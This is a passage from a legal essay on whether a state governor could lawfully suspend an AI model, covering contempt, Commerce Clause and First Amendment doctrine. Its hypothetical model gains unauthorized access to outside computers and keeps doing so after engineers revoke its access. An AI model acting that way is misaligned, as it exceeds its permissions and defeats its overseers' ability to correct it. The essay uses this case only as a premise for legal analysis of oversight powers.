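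The state would therefore probably ask a court for an injunction on the first day. An executive who disobeyed it could be in contempt. California law generally caps the fine for an act of contempt at $1,000, which is no stronger a deterrent than the emergency statute. But if a person is able to carry out a required act and refuses, a judge can also jail that person until they comply. An officer named in an injunction to disable the model would face this threat immediately, provided the officer had the power to disable it.

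Investors and customers might put more pressure on the company than any fine. Four days after the Commerce Department's order in June, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) described the government's ability to shut Anthropic down as a problem for its planned share sale. A developer that openly defied a governor would add a legal fight to that uncertainty, and hospitals and banks might not want to depend on a service that a judge could shut off at any moment. But if customers would leave after a two-week interruption, the company also has a strong commercial reason to fight the order in court.

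### Leaving the state

A company could move its headquarters to avoid such orders, but it could hardly do so in time to escape one. Reincorporating in another state would not help, because most of these companies are already Delaware corporations and California's jurisdiction rests on where they do business. In *Hertz Corp. v. Friend* (2010), a case about access to federal courts, the Supreme Court defined a company's principal place of business as the place where its officers direct and control it, and said that a mail drop or a bare office would not count. If a San Francisco developer announced during an emergency that its headquarters was now in Austin, the announcement would change nothing while its executives were still working in San Francisco.

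OpenAI is also constrained by its 2025 agreement with the California Attorney General, in which it promised to keep its headquarters in California and to give at least 21 days' written notice before agreeing to move them. The notice period is a week longer than the imagined order would last, and it does not begin if the notice omits material facts. Disputes under the agreement go to the San Francisco Superior Court. OpenAI could still leave eventually, because the promise is subject to the directors' duties under Delaware law and to the nonprofit board's ability to advance its mission. The board might decide that repeated shutdowns in California justified moving.

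A company could respond more quickly by moving the controls. Within days, it could give employees in London or Seattle sole authority to disable a model and remove everyone in San Francisco's access to the controls. This would make the order harder to carry out, but a chief executive in San Francisco could still tell the employees in London or Seattle to comply, and moving the controls after the governor had issued the order would look like evasion.

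Relocation could work better over a year or two. A developer that moved its leadership to Texas would no longer be at home in California, and California's governor would lose the best basis for a worldwide service order. The governor could still restrict the service Californians receive and give orders to any engineers who remained. Many probably would remain, since skilled staff are a major reason these companies are in the Bay Area. OpenAI's agreement says the company grew largely because California gave it access to talent and ideas.

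A company may gain more from threatening to leave a state than from leaving. According to the same agreement, OpenAI provides California with thousands of jobs and more than a billion dollars a year in economic benefit. A governor deciding whether to issue an order, or legislators deciding whether to raise the $1,000 fine, would have to consider how much of that the state might lose if the company left.

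## Whether the order unlawfully burdens interstate commerce

A court can order a San Francisco company to switch off a model that runs in Indiana, but whether California may demand the shutdown is a separate question. Most of the people who would lose the service live in other states or abroad, and none of them voted for California's governor. The company would raise that objection on its own behalf under the dormant Commerce Clause.

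### Three tests

To apply the dormant Commerce Clause, which judges have inferred from Congress's power over interstate commerce, courts ask up to three questions about a state measure:

1. Does it discriminate against outsiders? Courts nearly always strike down a measure that favors the state's own businesses, unless the state proves that it has a legitimate purpose and no other way to achieve it.
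2. Does it directly control business that takes place wholly in other states? Courts disagree about how much of this test remains.
3. If it treats everyone alike, is its burden on interstate commerce "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits"? ("Putative" means claimed.) Lawyers call this *Pike* balancing.

The Pike test takes its name from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). An Arizona official ordered a company that grew cantaloupes in the state to pack them there instead of just across the border in California, so that buyers would know the high-quality fruit came from Arizona. To comply, the company would have had to spend $200,000 on a packing plant it did not need. The Supreme Court struck down the order and said that the burden a state may impose depends on the local interest at stake and on whether the state could serve that interest as well with less effect on other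 states. Because the case involved an order against a single company, a governor could not avoid the test by arguing that an emergency order is not a statute.

### What the pork case decided

The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made interstate commerce challenges harder to win. The case concerned Proposition 12, a measure California voters approved in 2018 that bans the sale in the state of pork from breeding pigs kept in stalls too small to turn around in, or from their offspring. California imports nearly all its pork, so farmers elsewhere would initially bear most of the cost. Two producer groups sued, estimating that compliance would raise farm costs by 9.2 percent.

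The producers conceded that the law treated California's own pig farmers no better. They asked instead for a nearly automatic rule against any state law that has the practical effect of controlling commerce elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that rule. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, explained that the older cases had involved states manipulating prices to protect local sellers. He added that many ordinary laws, such as income taxes and environmental rules, change what people do in other states. After *Ross*, a company cannot defeat a shutdown order merely by showing that it affected a hospital in Ohio.

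Gorsuch distinguished Proposition 12, which applied only to pork that companies chose to sell in California, from the Illinois law in *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982). Some of the justices in that case thought Illinois could not directly regulate share purchases that took place wholly outside the state. An order to stop serving customers in Ohio looks more like the Illinois law.

The justices split four ways on *Pike* balancing:

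| Justices | Could a court weigh this law's burdens against its benefits? | Had the producers alleged a substantial burden? | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gorsuch, Thomas | No | No | Uphold the dismissal |
| Barrett | No | Yes | Uphold the dismissal |
| Sotomayor, Kagan | Yes | No | Uphold the dismissal |
| Roberts, Alito, Kavanaugh, Jackson | Yes | Yes | Send the case back |

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), six justices thought a court could weigh a state law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits, and five thought the pork producers had alleged a substantial burden. The producers still lost because only four justices held both views.

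Justice Barrett's position in *Ross* matters most for AI. She saw no way to compare money with the voters' moral objection to cruelty, but the benefit of stopping a dangerous model would be fewer deaths, injuries and losses, which judges are used to comparing with costs. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), for example, the Court struck down an Illinois rule on truck mudguards after considering the expense, the delay, and the danger of changing them at the state line. If the justices kept to their views in *Ross*, a clear majority would be willing to weigh an AI order's burdens against its benefits, so the governor's lawyers could not rely on *Ross* to avoid the balancing test.

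### A state that burdens its own company

The company would have trouble proving protectionism because it is itself a California business. In *Minnesota v. Clover Leaf Creamery Co.* (1981), the Court upheld a ban on plastic milk containers partly because it had no reason to suspect that local firms would gain and outside firms would lose. Here, some of the rivals that would gain customers are in Washington and Texas. Local businesses that bear much of a measure's burden can also fight it through state politics, which helps outsiders who have no vote there. The San Francisco company employs Californians and can lobby their legislators.

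A governor could undo this advantage by trying to spare local people, for example by letting California hospitals keep the model while hospitals everywhere else lost it. That would resemble two cases in which states tried to keep something useful for themselves. In *H.P. Hood & Sons v. Du Mond* (1949), New York refused to let a Boston distributor open another milk depot, partly to protect the supply of milk to New York towns. The Court ruled against the state, saying that "no home embargoes" would hold back a producer's exports. In *New England Power Co. v. New Hampshire* (1982), it struck down an order that stopped a company from exporting hydroelectric power, which the state wanted for its own residents because it was cheap.

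Both states were regulating businesses that operated inside their borders, so a governor cannot win just by showing that the developer is local. But both states were also reserving a resource for their own residents. The worldwide service order does not do this, because Californians would lose the model along with everyone else. Exempting only California hospitals would favor residents, so any hospital exemption should cover hospitals everywhere.

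Quarantine is a better comparison for the governor. *Maine v. Taylor* (1986) concerned a ban on importing live baitfish, which openly discriminated against fish from other states. The Court upheld it because Maine had shown that imported fish might carry parasites and unwanted species into its waters, and that nobody had a satisfactory way to inspect them. Maine did not have to wait until scientists fully understood the risk. A governor could argue that a state may likewise act on a risk from an AI model before it is fully understood.

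The comparison has limits, because Maine had experts who had studied the parasites, while the governor's advisers would be relying mainly on the company's own summary. The worldwide service order would also keep a product from people elsewhere, some of whom would gladly take the risk, whereas Maine was keeping a hazard out of its own waters. However, a governor who treated everyone alike would face a much less strict standard than Maine, which had discriminated against interstate commerce.

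### Art sales in New York and medical waste in Kentucky

The worldwide service order is most vulnerable under the direct control test because of two decisions by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

A California law gave artists 5 percent of the price when someone resold their work, if the sale took place in California or the seller lived there. Artists and their estates sued Christie's, Sotheby's and eBay for unpaid royalties, according to Willamette Law Online's *Sam Francis Found. v. Christies* (2015). In *Sam Francis Foundation v. Christies, Inc* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that California could not apply the law to sales in other states, even if the seller lived in California, as Ochoa (2015) explains in *California's Resale Royalty Statute Violates the Dormant Commerce Clause*.

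That holding is a problem for a governor because it rejects the idea that a state may regulate its own residents wherever they do business. In her Ninth Circuit concurrence, Judge Berzon agreed that California could not regulate out-of-state sales conducted by out-of-state agents, but thought the majority should have decided only that. Her approach would leave open whether California may regulate sales that a Californian conducts from within the state, which is closer to what the San Francisco company does.

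The other decision, the Ninth Circuit's *Daniels Sharpsmart, Inc. v. Smith* (2018), involved medical waste. California required companies to incinerate certain waste, but in 2014 the state had no incinerator for some of it. Daniels sent the waste to Kentucky and Indiana, where plants treated it with heat instead, according to Horvitz & Levy's *California likely violates Commerce Clause by enforcing state law* (2026). California officials tried to enforce the incineration rule anyway. The court upheld a preliminary injunction against them because Daniels was likely to win its commerce claim. It also shielded the officials from damages because the law had not been clear when they acted, as Justia's *Daniels Sharpsmart, Inc. v. Smith* (2018) notes.

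The company would compare its model to the waste, since both leave California for states that permit what happens to them there, and California tries to control them anyway. The governor would answer that a treatment plant in Kentucky endangered nobody in California, whereas a model in Texas can attack a hospital in Fresno. *Ross* supports that answer by citing a criminal case, *Strassheim v. Daily* (1911), for the rule that a state may not prosecute people for acts elsewhere that neither cause harm inside the state nor aim to. This implies that a state has more power over outside acts that do cause harm inside it. A governor with evidence of a threat to Californians could use that point to distinguish both Ninth Circuit decisions.

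It is uncertain how much of either decision survives *Ross*. Both depend on the idea that a state may not control commerce wholly outside its borders, and *Ross* reinterpreted the main case behind that idea as one about discrimination. According to a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, the dormant Commerce Clause will no longer set territorial limits on the states, although something else in the Constitution must. If that is right, the company could make much the same objection under a different part of the Constitution.

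There is good reason to think the core of the rule remains. Brilmayer (2022) argued in a brief to the justices that the pork case did not raise the rule's central concern, direct regulation of business in other states. In 2025, after *Ross*, the federal appeals court for Minnesota applied the rule. American Innovators Network's *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), a memo for a group that speaks for AI startups, reports that the court struck down Minnesota's attempt to regulate the price of drugs that manufacturers sold to wholesalers outside the state, without finding discrimination. Litigation over the rule continues, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Kwame Raoul* (2026), a brief in an Illinois case, defends it as fundamental. Schmitt, writing in the *William & Mary Law Review*, grounds the rule in the sovereignty of the state whose affairs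 another state tries to regulate.

A federal trial judge in California must follow the Ninth Circuit unless a later Supreme Court decision is clearly irreconcilable with it. *Ross* probably does not meet that standard, because Gorsuch distinguished direct regulation of out-of-state transactions from the law he was upholding. California's state courts and the federal courts in New York do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit, so the San Francisco company would have a good reason to sue in federal court in California.

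### AI and the national market

Critics of state AI laws argue that the industry is too national for states to govern piecemeal. In *The Obstruction Doctrine*, Frazier (2026) finds an unnamed principle in more than a century of Supreme Court decisions that individual states may not decide certain questions of national consequence. He warns that state and local obstruction could deprive innovators and consumers of AI's benefits. R Street Institute's *Congress Should Lead on AI Policy, Not the States* distinguishes AI from pork on the ground that developing and deploying AI involves interstate commerce much more than older industries did. *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, from the venture capital firm a16z, would let states regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders, but not how developers build models. That division would permit most in-state access orders and forbid the development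 order.

These critics have stronger policy arguments than legal ones. In *Ross*, the Supreme Court rejected a similar plea for national uniformity from an industry that California can hardly avoid affecting, and told the producers to take it to Congress. Frazier appeals to the spirit of the Constitution, but courts don't apply that as a test. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025) criticizes courts' reluctance since *Ross* to weigh a state law's local benefits against harm elsewhere.

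Defenders of state laws reply that online services no longer have to be the same everywhere. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (2026) describes how the courts' view changed. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, a federal judge blocked a New York law on adult material online because publishers then had no way to tell New Yorkers from anyone else. By 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas age-verification law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, websites could locate users and adjust their services state by state. *Paxton* was a First Amendment case, but the essay argues that the Court's reasoning also weakens claims that state AI rules excessively burden commerce. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause* likewise argues that the validity of state internet rules depends partly on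 whether services can reliably locate their users.

In an example from The Volokh Conspiracy, Amazon sellers objected that a Kentucky law against price gouging in effect controlled what they charged in other states. The court upheld the law because that effect came from Amazon's choice not to let sellers set different prices in different states. A similar objection would fail for the same reason if an AI developer could block users in California but chose to withdraw its model nationwide.

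The Harvard essay defends existing state AI laws partly on the ground that they do not try to regulate conduct wholly outside the state. This defense works much better for the in-state access order than for the other two. The worldwide service order does regulate out-of-state conduct when a customer in Frankfurt uses a server in Texas. But neither side in the debate was writing about a home state's emergency order. The usual fear is that fifty states will impose conflicting rules, and a two-week stop creates no conflict because no state requires a developer to keep a model running. If only a company's home state could stop its service everywhere, the company would also face such orders from only one governor. The objection would be that California's governor could then decide what much of the world may use.

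### What the courts have ruled so far

No court appears to have decided whether a state AI law violates the dormant Commerce Clause. xAI, a developer owned by SpaceX, raised the issue in April 2026 when it sued over Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*, xAI objected that the law applied to any system that affected even one Colorado resident. Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act* reports that the company based its claim of extraterritorial regulation on both the Commerce Clause and the separation of powers among the states. Pleading both would leave xAI a basis for the claim if a court decided that *Ross* had removed the territorial limit from the Commerce Clause.

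The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The court did not rule on the claim because it granted both sides' request to suspend enforcement while Colorado considered changes to the law or new rules, HR Dive reported. A Minnesota case also left the question open. In September, the judge refused to block a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images, but xAI had raised only the First Amendment and the judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

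One of xAI's arguments in its Colorado lawsuit would help California's governor. Baker Botts' *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* notes that the company stressed that it is headquartered in Palo Alto and has no offices in Colorado. If Colorado may not regulate development because the work happens in California, California has a better claim to regulate it.

The most relevant recent ruling concerns pornography, not AI. Fisher (2026), in *Utah location verification law for porn sites is blocked*, reports that a federal judge found that a Utah law requiring sites to keep adult content from underage users in the state unconstitutionally burdens interstate commerce. Aylo (2026), the company that sued, said in its complaint that it had already left the relevant Utah market but still faced large penalties unless it changed its operations worldwide. Easy geolocation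 has not ended these disputes, because users can disguise their location and a law can still hold the website responsible.

### The tests applied to the three orders

The in-state access order should survive a Commerce Clause challenge. It does not favor local firms and covers only service inside California, and *Ross* confirms that a state may generally ban the sale of products it considers harmful if it does not discriminate. The Utah case is one more reason to require only reasonable blocking measures, since penalizing the company for every Californian who disguised their location could give the order national reach.

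The worldwide service order would pass the discrimination test, but the other two tests are difficult. On direct control, the company would cite *Sam Francis* and argue that California may not stop a sale from a server in Texas to a customer in Ohio. The governor would reply that the company's managers run the service from San Francisco and that the model threatens people in California. If some of the servers were in California, the state could clearly stop those, so a judge might uphold at least part of the order. Otherwise, the state's case would depend on the managers' location and the threatened harm.

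The *Pike* balance depends more on the danger. The test counts *local* benefits, and in *Edgar* the Court gave Illinois no credit for protecting shareholders who lived elsewhere. The governor would have to show how the order benefits Californians, and could not count people the model might harm elsewhere. A credible threat to California's hospitals would justify a heavy burden on interstate commerce, but the limited harm in the Hugging Face break-in probably would not.

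The burden may be smaller than it first appears. In *Exxon Corp. v. Governor of Maryland* (1978), the Court held that the Commerce Clause protects the interstate market, not particular firms. If customers could switch to a rival's model for two weeks, the order would mostly move business from one supplier to another. Hospitals and banks that had built the model into their systems might not be able to switch that quickly, and the danger to patients would count as part of the burden, as road safety did in *Bibb*. The company would also propose a lighter measure, such as cutting off the tools that let the model act on outside servers while keeping the chat app running. The governor has a good reply in the imagined case, because engineers have already revoked the model's access once and it carried on.

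The balance would also depend on how long the order lasts. Two weeks gives outside experts time to test the company's fix. By the third or fourth renewal, customers would have lost much more, and the governor would have had time to find a narrower remedy. On the imagined facts, a single 14-day worldwide order would probably survive *Pike* balancing if the governor had good evidence of danger to California, but a court could still strike down much of it under the direct-control test. The company could also argue that the order burdens trade with other countries, because courts are usually stricter with states when foreign trade is involved.

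The development order does not take any service away from customers at first, so it should fare better under *Pike* than the worldwide service order. The governor could also quote Justice Kavanaugh, who objected in *Ross* to California regulating farms in other states but accepted that each state may regulate production within its own borders as it sees fit. Engineers who train a model from an office in San Francisco are producing it in California. A court might still compare the computing in Texas to the waste treatment in Kentucky, but the comparison is weak if the instructions come from people in California and the risk falls on people there. As under the Emergency Services Act, the weakest part of the order is the ban on internal use by employees in Seattle or London.

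## Whether suspending a model violates the First Amendment

The San Francisco company would also argue that its model produces speech, so a governor cannot suspend it, just as a governor cannot close a newspaper. This objection would apply because the First Amendment binds governors as well as Congress, even though California's emergency statute exempts only newspapers and broadcasters, and only from commandeering. But states regulate many activities that involve words. The result would depend mostly on why the governor issued the order.

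### Whose speech the order would stop

The company could make three claims of differing strength: that its code and design choices are its own speech, that the model's outputs are speech, and that users have a right to receive those outputs.

Courts have often protected code. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel sided with a mathematician who needed a government license to publish the source code of his encryption program, reasoning that programmers use source code to exchange ideas. But the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued another, so it is not binding precedent. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another federal appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. In *Universal City Studios v.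 Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an injunction against a website that had posted a program for unlocking DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech, but found that the injunction targeted its ability to unlock discs, not the ideas it conveyed.

*Corley* helps a governor because the governor's concern would be what the model can do, not what its code expresses. The company's claim is even weaker for the weights. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are machine instructions that no human can read. They compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and say the Ninth Circuit declined to protect object code in *Bernstein*. The panel actually left that issue open, so the comparison supports them less than they suggest.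 In any case, none of the three test orders would stop the company from publishing or discussing its code.

A claim based on design choices would rely on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that a social media platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards. AI developers make comparable choices. For example, Anthropic trains its model Claude to follow a written constitution of principles, as the D.C. Circuit described in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). But Justice Barrett, concurring in *Moody*, doubted that the reasoning always extends to AI. She asked whether any human has made an expressive choice if a platform's owners let a language model decide which posts are hateful. Her doubt is a serious problem for the company in the imagined case, because it never chose to have its model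 open outside accounts.

The leading case on whether AI output is speech is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). A Florida mother sued the company over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to its chatbots. The company asked a federal court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. The judge declined to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had reviewed the ruling.

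Later cases, such as xAI's failed attempt to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools for fake nude images, have not settled the issue either. xAI also failed to get an injunction against a California law that requires developers to disclose their training data, and the state has urged the Ninth Circuit to uphold that decision, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. That case is about what a company must tell the public, which is a different question from whether a chatbot's answers are speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect text that a person produces with a model, much as they protect what a person writes with any other tool, without treating the model itself as a speaker.

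The users' claim is the strongest because it does not require the model to be a speaker. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans write to the post office before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. The Court relied on the American readers' rights, so the foreign authors' rights did not matter. Mark and Scher object that a listener does not turn a noise into speech, and they give the example of a tree falling in a forest. But a chatbot, unlike a falling tree, can explain subjects such as tax law to its users. A judge would probably accept, or at least assume, that users have some First Amendment interest in a chatbot's answers.

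The First Amendment does not protect this interest for some users abroad. The Supreme Court held in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020) that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. The bank in Frankfurt would therefore have no speech claim against the worldwide service order, but the hospital in Ohio would have one.

### How strictly a court would review the order

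Courts apply different levels of scrutiny depending on what a measure targets.

| Level | When it applies | What the governor would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Rational basis | The order regulates conduct that expresses nothing | A rational connection to a legitimate purpose |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The order restricts speech, but for reasons unrelated to its content | An important interest, and a burden on speech not substantially greater than necessary |
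| Strict scrutiny | The order restricts speech because of its topic or viewpoint | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |

Governors nearly always win under rational basis review and usually lose under strict scrutiny. Intermediate scrutiny depends much more on the evidence.

A restriction on speech can survive strict scrutiny. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court applied a demanding standard and still upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully, without requiring proof that either group in the case was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher think *Holder* would help a government restrict a model that could spread biological weapons, but warn that some judges may find the risk of losing control of a model too abstract. Courts would also probably defer less to a governor than to the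 federal government in *Holder*, because that case involved foreign affairs, which are a federal responsibility.

A company targeted alone by an order would ask for stricter review than ordinary intermediate scrutiny. In *Madsen v. Women's Health Center* (1994), a case about protesters outside a Florida abortion clinic, the Supreme Court said that a content-neutral injunction may burden no more speech than necessary to serve a significant interest. Injunctions get closer review than general laws because a judge can use them to single out particular people. An emergency order that names one company carries the same risk, which gives a governor another reason to write a rule covering any model that behaves the same way.

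### What the model does and what it says

*Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) is the most favorable precedent for a governor. New York officials tried to close an adult bookstore for a year under a public health law after a deputy saw prostitution inside. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect the store from closure, because prostitution was not expression and the closure had nothing to do with the books. By analogy, a state that suspends a model for gaining unauthorized access to computers is not censoring the model's answers.

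The company would reply that the bookstore in *Arcara* could sell the same books at another address, while the worldwide service order bars the company from offering the suspended model anywhere. *Arcara* also left room for closer review when a measure singles out businesses engaged in expression. And the prostitution in that case was no part of selling books, whereas a model generates text both when it opens an account and when it answers a question about history.

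This last argument makes the line between action and speech harder to draw but doesn't erase it. A person who breaks into a bank's computers by typing commands has committed a crime, and the typing doesn't make it speech. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that when an AI agent is used to access a computer, the federal hacking law treats a person, not the agent, as the one accessing it (Masnick, 2026, *Ninth Circuit*). That reasoning would help a governor treat a break-in as something the company did with software. It might also help users: if people are responsible for what they do through a model, they can also claim what they write with one as their own speech.

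A court would probably use the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which applies when a single activity combines speech with conduct. David O'Brien had burned his draft card to protest the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction because the government had a substantial interest in keeping draft cards intact, that interest was unrelated to his message, and the law restricted expression no more than the interest required. An interest in stopping unauthorized access to computers is similarly unrelated to anything the model tells its users. The parties would dispute whether the order restricted more expression than necessary.

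Developers in New York could also invoke the state constitution. When *Arcara* returned to New York's highest court, the judges ruled for the bookstore under that constitution, because officials had to show that closing the store was no broader than necessary to stop the prostitution. A New York developer could therefore get a form of heightened review in state court even if a federal court followed the Supreme Court's decision.

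### The TikTok cases

*TikTok v. Garland* (2025) involved the nearest example of a government shutting off a popular online service for security reasons. Congress had made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to support TikTok in the United States, where about 170 million people used it, unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and unanimously upheld the law. It used intermediate scrutiny because the government wanted to stop China from collecting Americans' data, an aim that didn't depend on the content of the videos they watched. The government had also argued that China might secretly manipulate what users saw, which is a concern about content, but the Court found that Congress would have passed the law for data security alone.

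A governor could cite *TikTok* to show that the loss of a service with millions of users does not trigger strict scrutiny if the reason is security. It also shows that officials can act on a serious risk before the worst harm has happened. But the Court stressed that its ruling was narrow, and the two situations are very different. Congress acted after years of investigation and negotiation, and it gave the parent company 270 days to sell, so TikTok could have continued under a new owner. The San Francisco company would have no equivalent option, and the governor would have decided alone, perhaps within a day.

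Montana tried a similar restriction in 2023, when it banned TikTok from operating within its borders, but a federal judge blocked the ban before it took effect. In *Alario v. Knudsen* (2023), the judge found that even under intermediate scrutiny the state had probably restricted more speech than necessary to protect its residents' data, and that legislators seemed more interested in opposing China than in protecting consumers. The Supreme Court's later TikTok decision weakens the judge's reasoning about data, but states still have no authority to conduct their own foreign policy. A governor defending an in-state access order would need evidence of a danger to Californians, preferably more specific than Montana's evidence.

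### Whether a shutdown is a prior restraint

If a court called the order a prior restraint, the governor would almost certainly lose. The rule against prior restraints dates from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), in which the Supreme Court struck down a state law that let officials shut a scandal sheet as a public nuisance. In the Pentagon Papers case, *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart, in a concurrence that later courts have often followed, would have required proof that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

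The government did win an injunction in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), when a Wisconsin judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after others published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the injunction. Mark and Scher point out that the government could prove what a hydrogen bomb does, while no AI system has shown comparable destructive power. The governor in the imagined case would rely on advisers who think the company's fix has probably failed, which falls well short of Stewart's standard.

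The company could argue that a suspension is a prior restraint because it would stop millions of answers, including harmless ones, before the model had given them. In *Near*, Minnesota also called its measure the closure of a nuisance, but the state closed the paper because of what the paper had printed and might print again. The Supreme Court treated the closure in *Arcara* differently because officials had not decided in advance that any particular material should be prohibited.

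California precedent also favors the governor. In *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003), which involved the same DVD-unlocking program as *Corley*, the California Supreme Court held that an injunction against posting the program was not a prior restraint, because a court could justify it without objecting to the program's message. The better view is therefore that a total suspension is a prior restraint only if the governor orders it because of the content of the model's output.

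If the order lets the company restart only when an official approves, it starts to work like a licensing scheme, which could bring back the First Amendment problem. Mark and Scher list the safeguards that courts expect when officials license speech: clear standards, a prompt decision, judicial review, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. Courts require less when a licensing scheme doesn't depend on content, but an official with no standards to apply could still refuse approval because of the political slant of a model's output. The order should therefore expire after 14 days, whether or not anyone has approved the fix.

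### When a governor has attacked the company

An otherwise constitutional order can fail if the governor issued it to punish the company for its opinions. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the NRA claimed that the head of New York's Department of Financial Services, which now houses the state's AI office, had pressured insurers to drop the group because of its advocacy. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed, even though the official had the power to regulate the insurers.

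The main recent example in AI is the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk and barred defense contractors from doing business with it.

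Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. It won in San Francisco, where Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, August 27, 2026). To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response.

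Much of the evidence of motive came from the officials' own words. Trump had called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY", and Hegseth had accused it of "a master class in arrogance". They announced the measures the day after the company's chief executive publicly explained its refusal. A Pentagon memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons for distrusting it. The government then had to prove that it would have done the same without the speech, not merely that it could have. It failed, partly because Anthropic had imposed similar restrictions for two years while officials praised its work and gave it security clearances.

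On September 25, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result on the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term it considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) had anticipated part of this reasoning in March, arguing that punishing a company for refusing to take part in something is not automatically punishing its speech. But it also described the officials' insults as close to an admission that they disliked what Anthropic was expressing.

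Neither ruling is necessarily final. The law firm Jones Walker notes that Judge Lin made her earlier injunction permanent and refused the government even a short stay, and Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that an appeal was likely. In the other case, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on October 13 to rehear it, and the case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because since 2018 it has overturned several panel decisions that favored the executive.

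A governor who suspends a model would, in one respect, be in a weaker position than the Pentagon. Courts give officials some leeway when they act as employers or customers, though Judge Lin found that the measures against Anthropic went too far to qualify. A governor could not claim that leeway for a shutdown order, because the order is purely a use of sovereign power and has nothing to do with what the state buys.

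Under the D.C. Circuit's reasoning, the San Francisco company's refusal to withdraw its model would not itself be speech, but an article by its chief executive criticizing the governor would be. If the governor had replied by calling the company arrogant and then issued the order the next day, the company would have a serious retaliation claim even if the danger were real. The governor's best defense would be a technical assessment that predates the quarrel, along with evidence that the state would have treated any other developer the same way. It would also help if the governor had not commented on the dispute on social media.

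### Two drafts of the same order

The wording of an order can change the level of scrutiny even when the command stays the same. A governor worried about the model's actions might write:

> The company shall stop serving the model for 14 days because the model has opened accounts on outside computers without permission and kept doing so after engineers revoked its access. The order ends early if independent testers find that the company has fixed this fault.

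A governor worried about harmful content might write:

> The company shall stop serving the model for 14 days, because the model gives the public dangerous and misleading answers. The order ends early if state officials find that the model's answers are safe.

A court would probably review the draft about outside accounts under *O'Brien*, because its reason for suspending the model concerns conduct, the testers have something definite to test, and no official has to read the model's answers to history questions. The company could still argue that a 14-day suspension is too long or that a narrower fix would work, though one such fix, revoking access, has already failed once.

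The draft about answers would very likely fail. It targets speech because of its content, so strict scrutiny would apply. It is also a prior restraint, because officials would decide which answers the public may hear. The word "misleading" is an especially bad choice because the Supreme Court has refused to treat false statements as a category without First Amendment protection. The company might also search the state's past statements for signs of a political motive. For example, Newsom's March 2026 order on state purchasing addressed "harmful bias" in AI models (Fredly, 2026, *Newsom Signs Order Requiring AI Companies to Prevent Misuse*). A state has more freedom to consider bias when it chooses what to buy than when it decides what everyone else may use.

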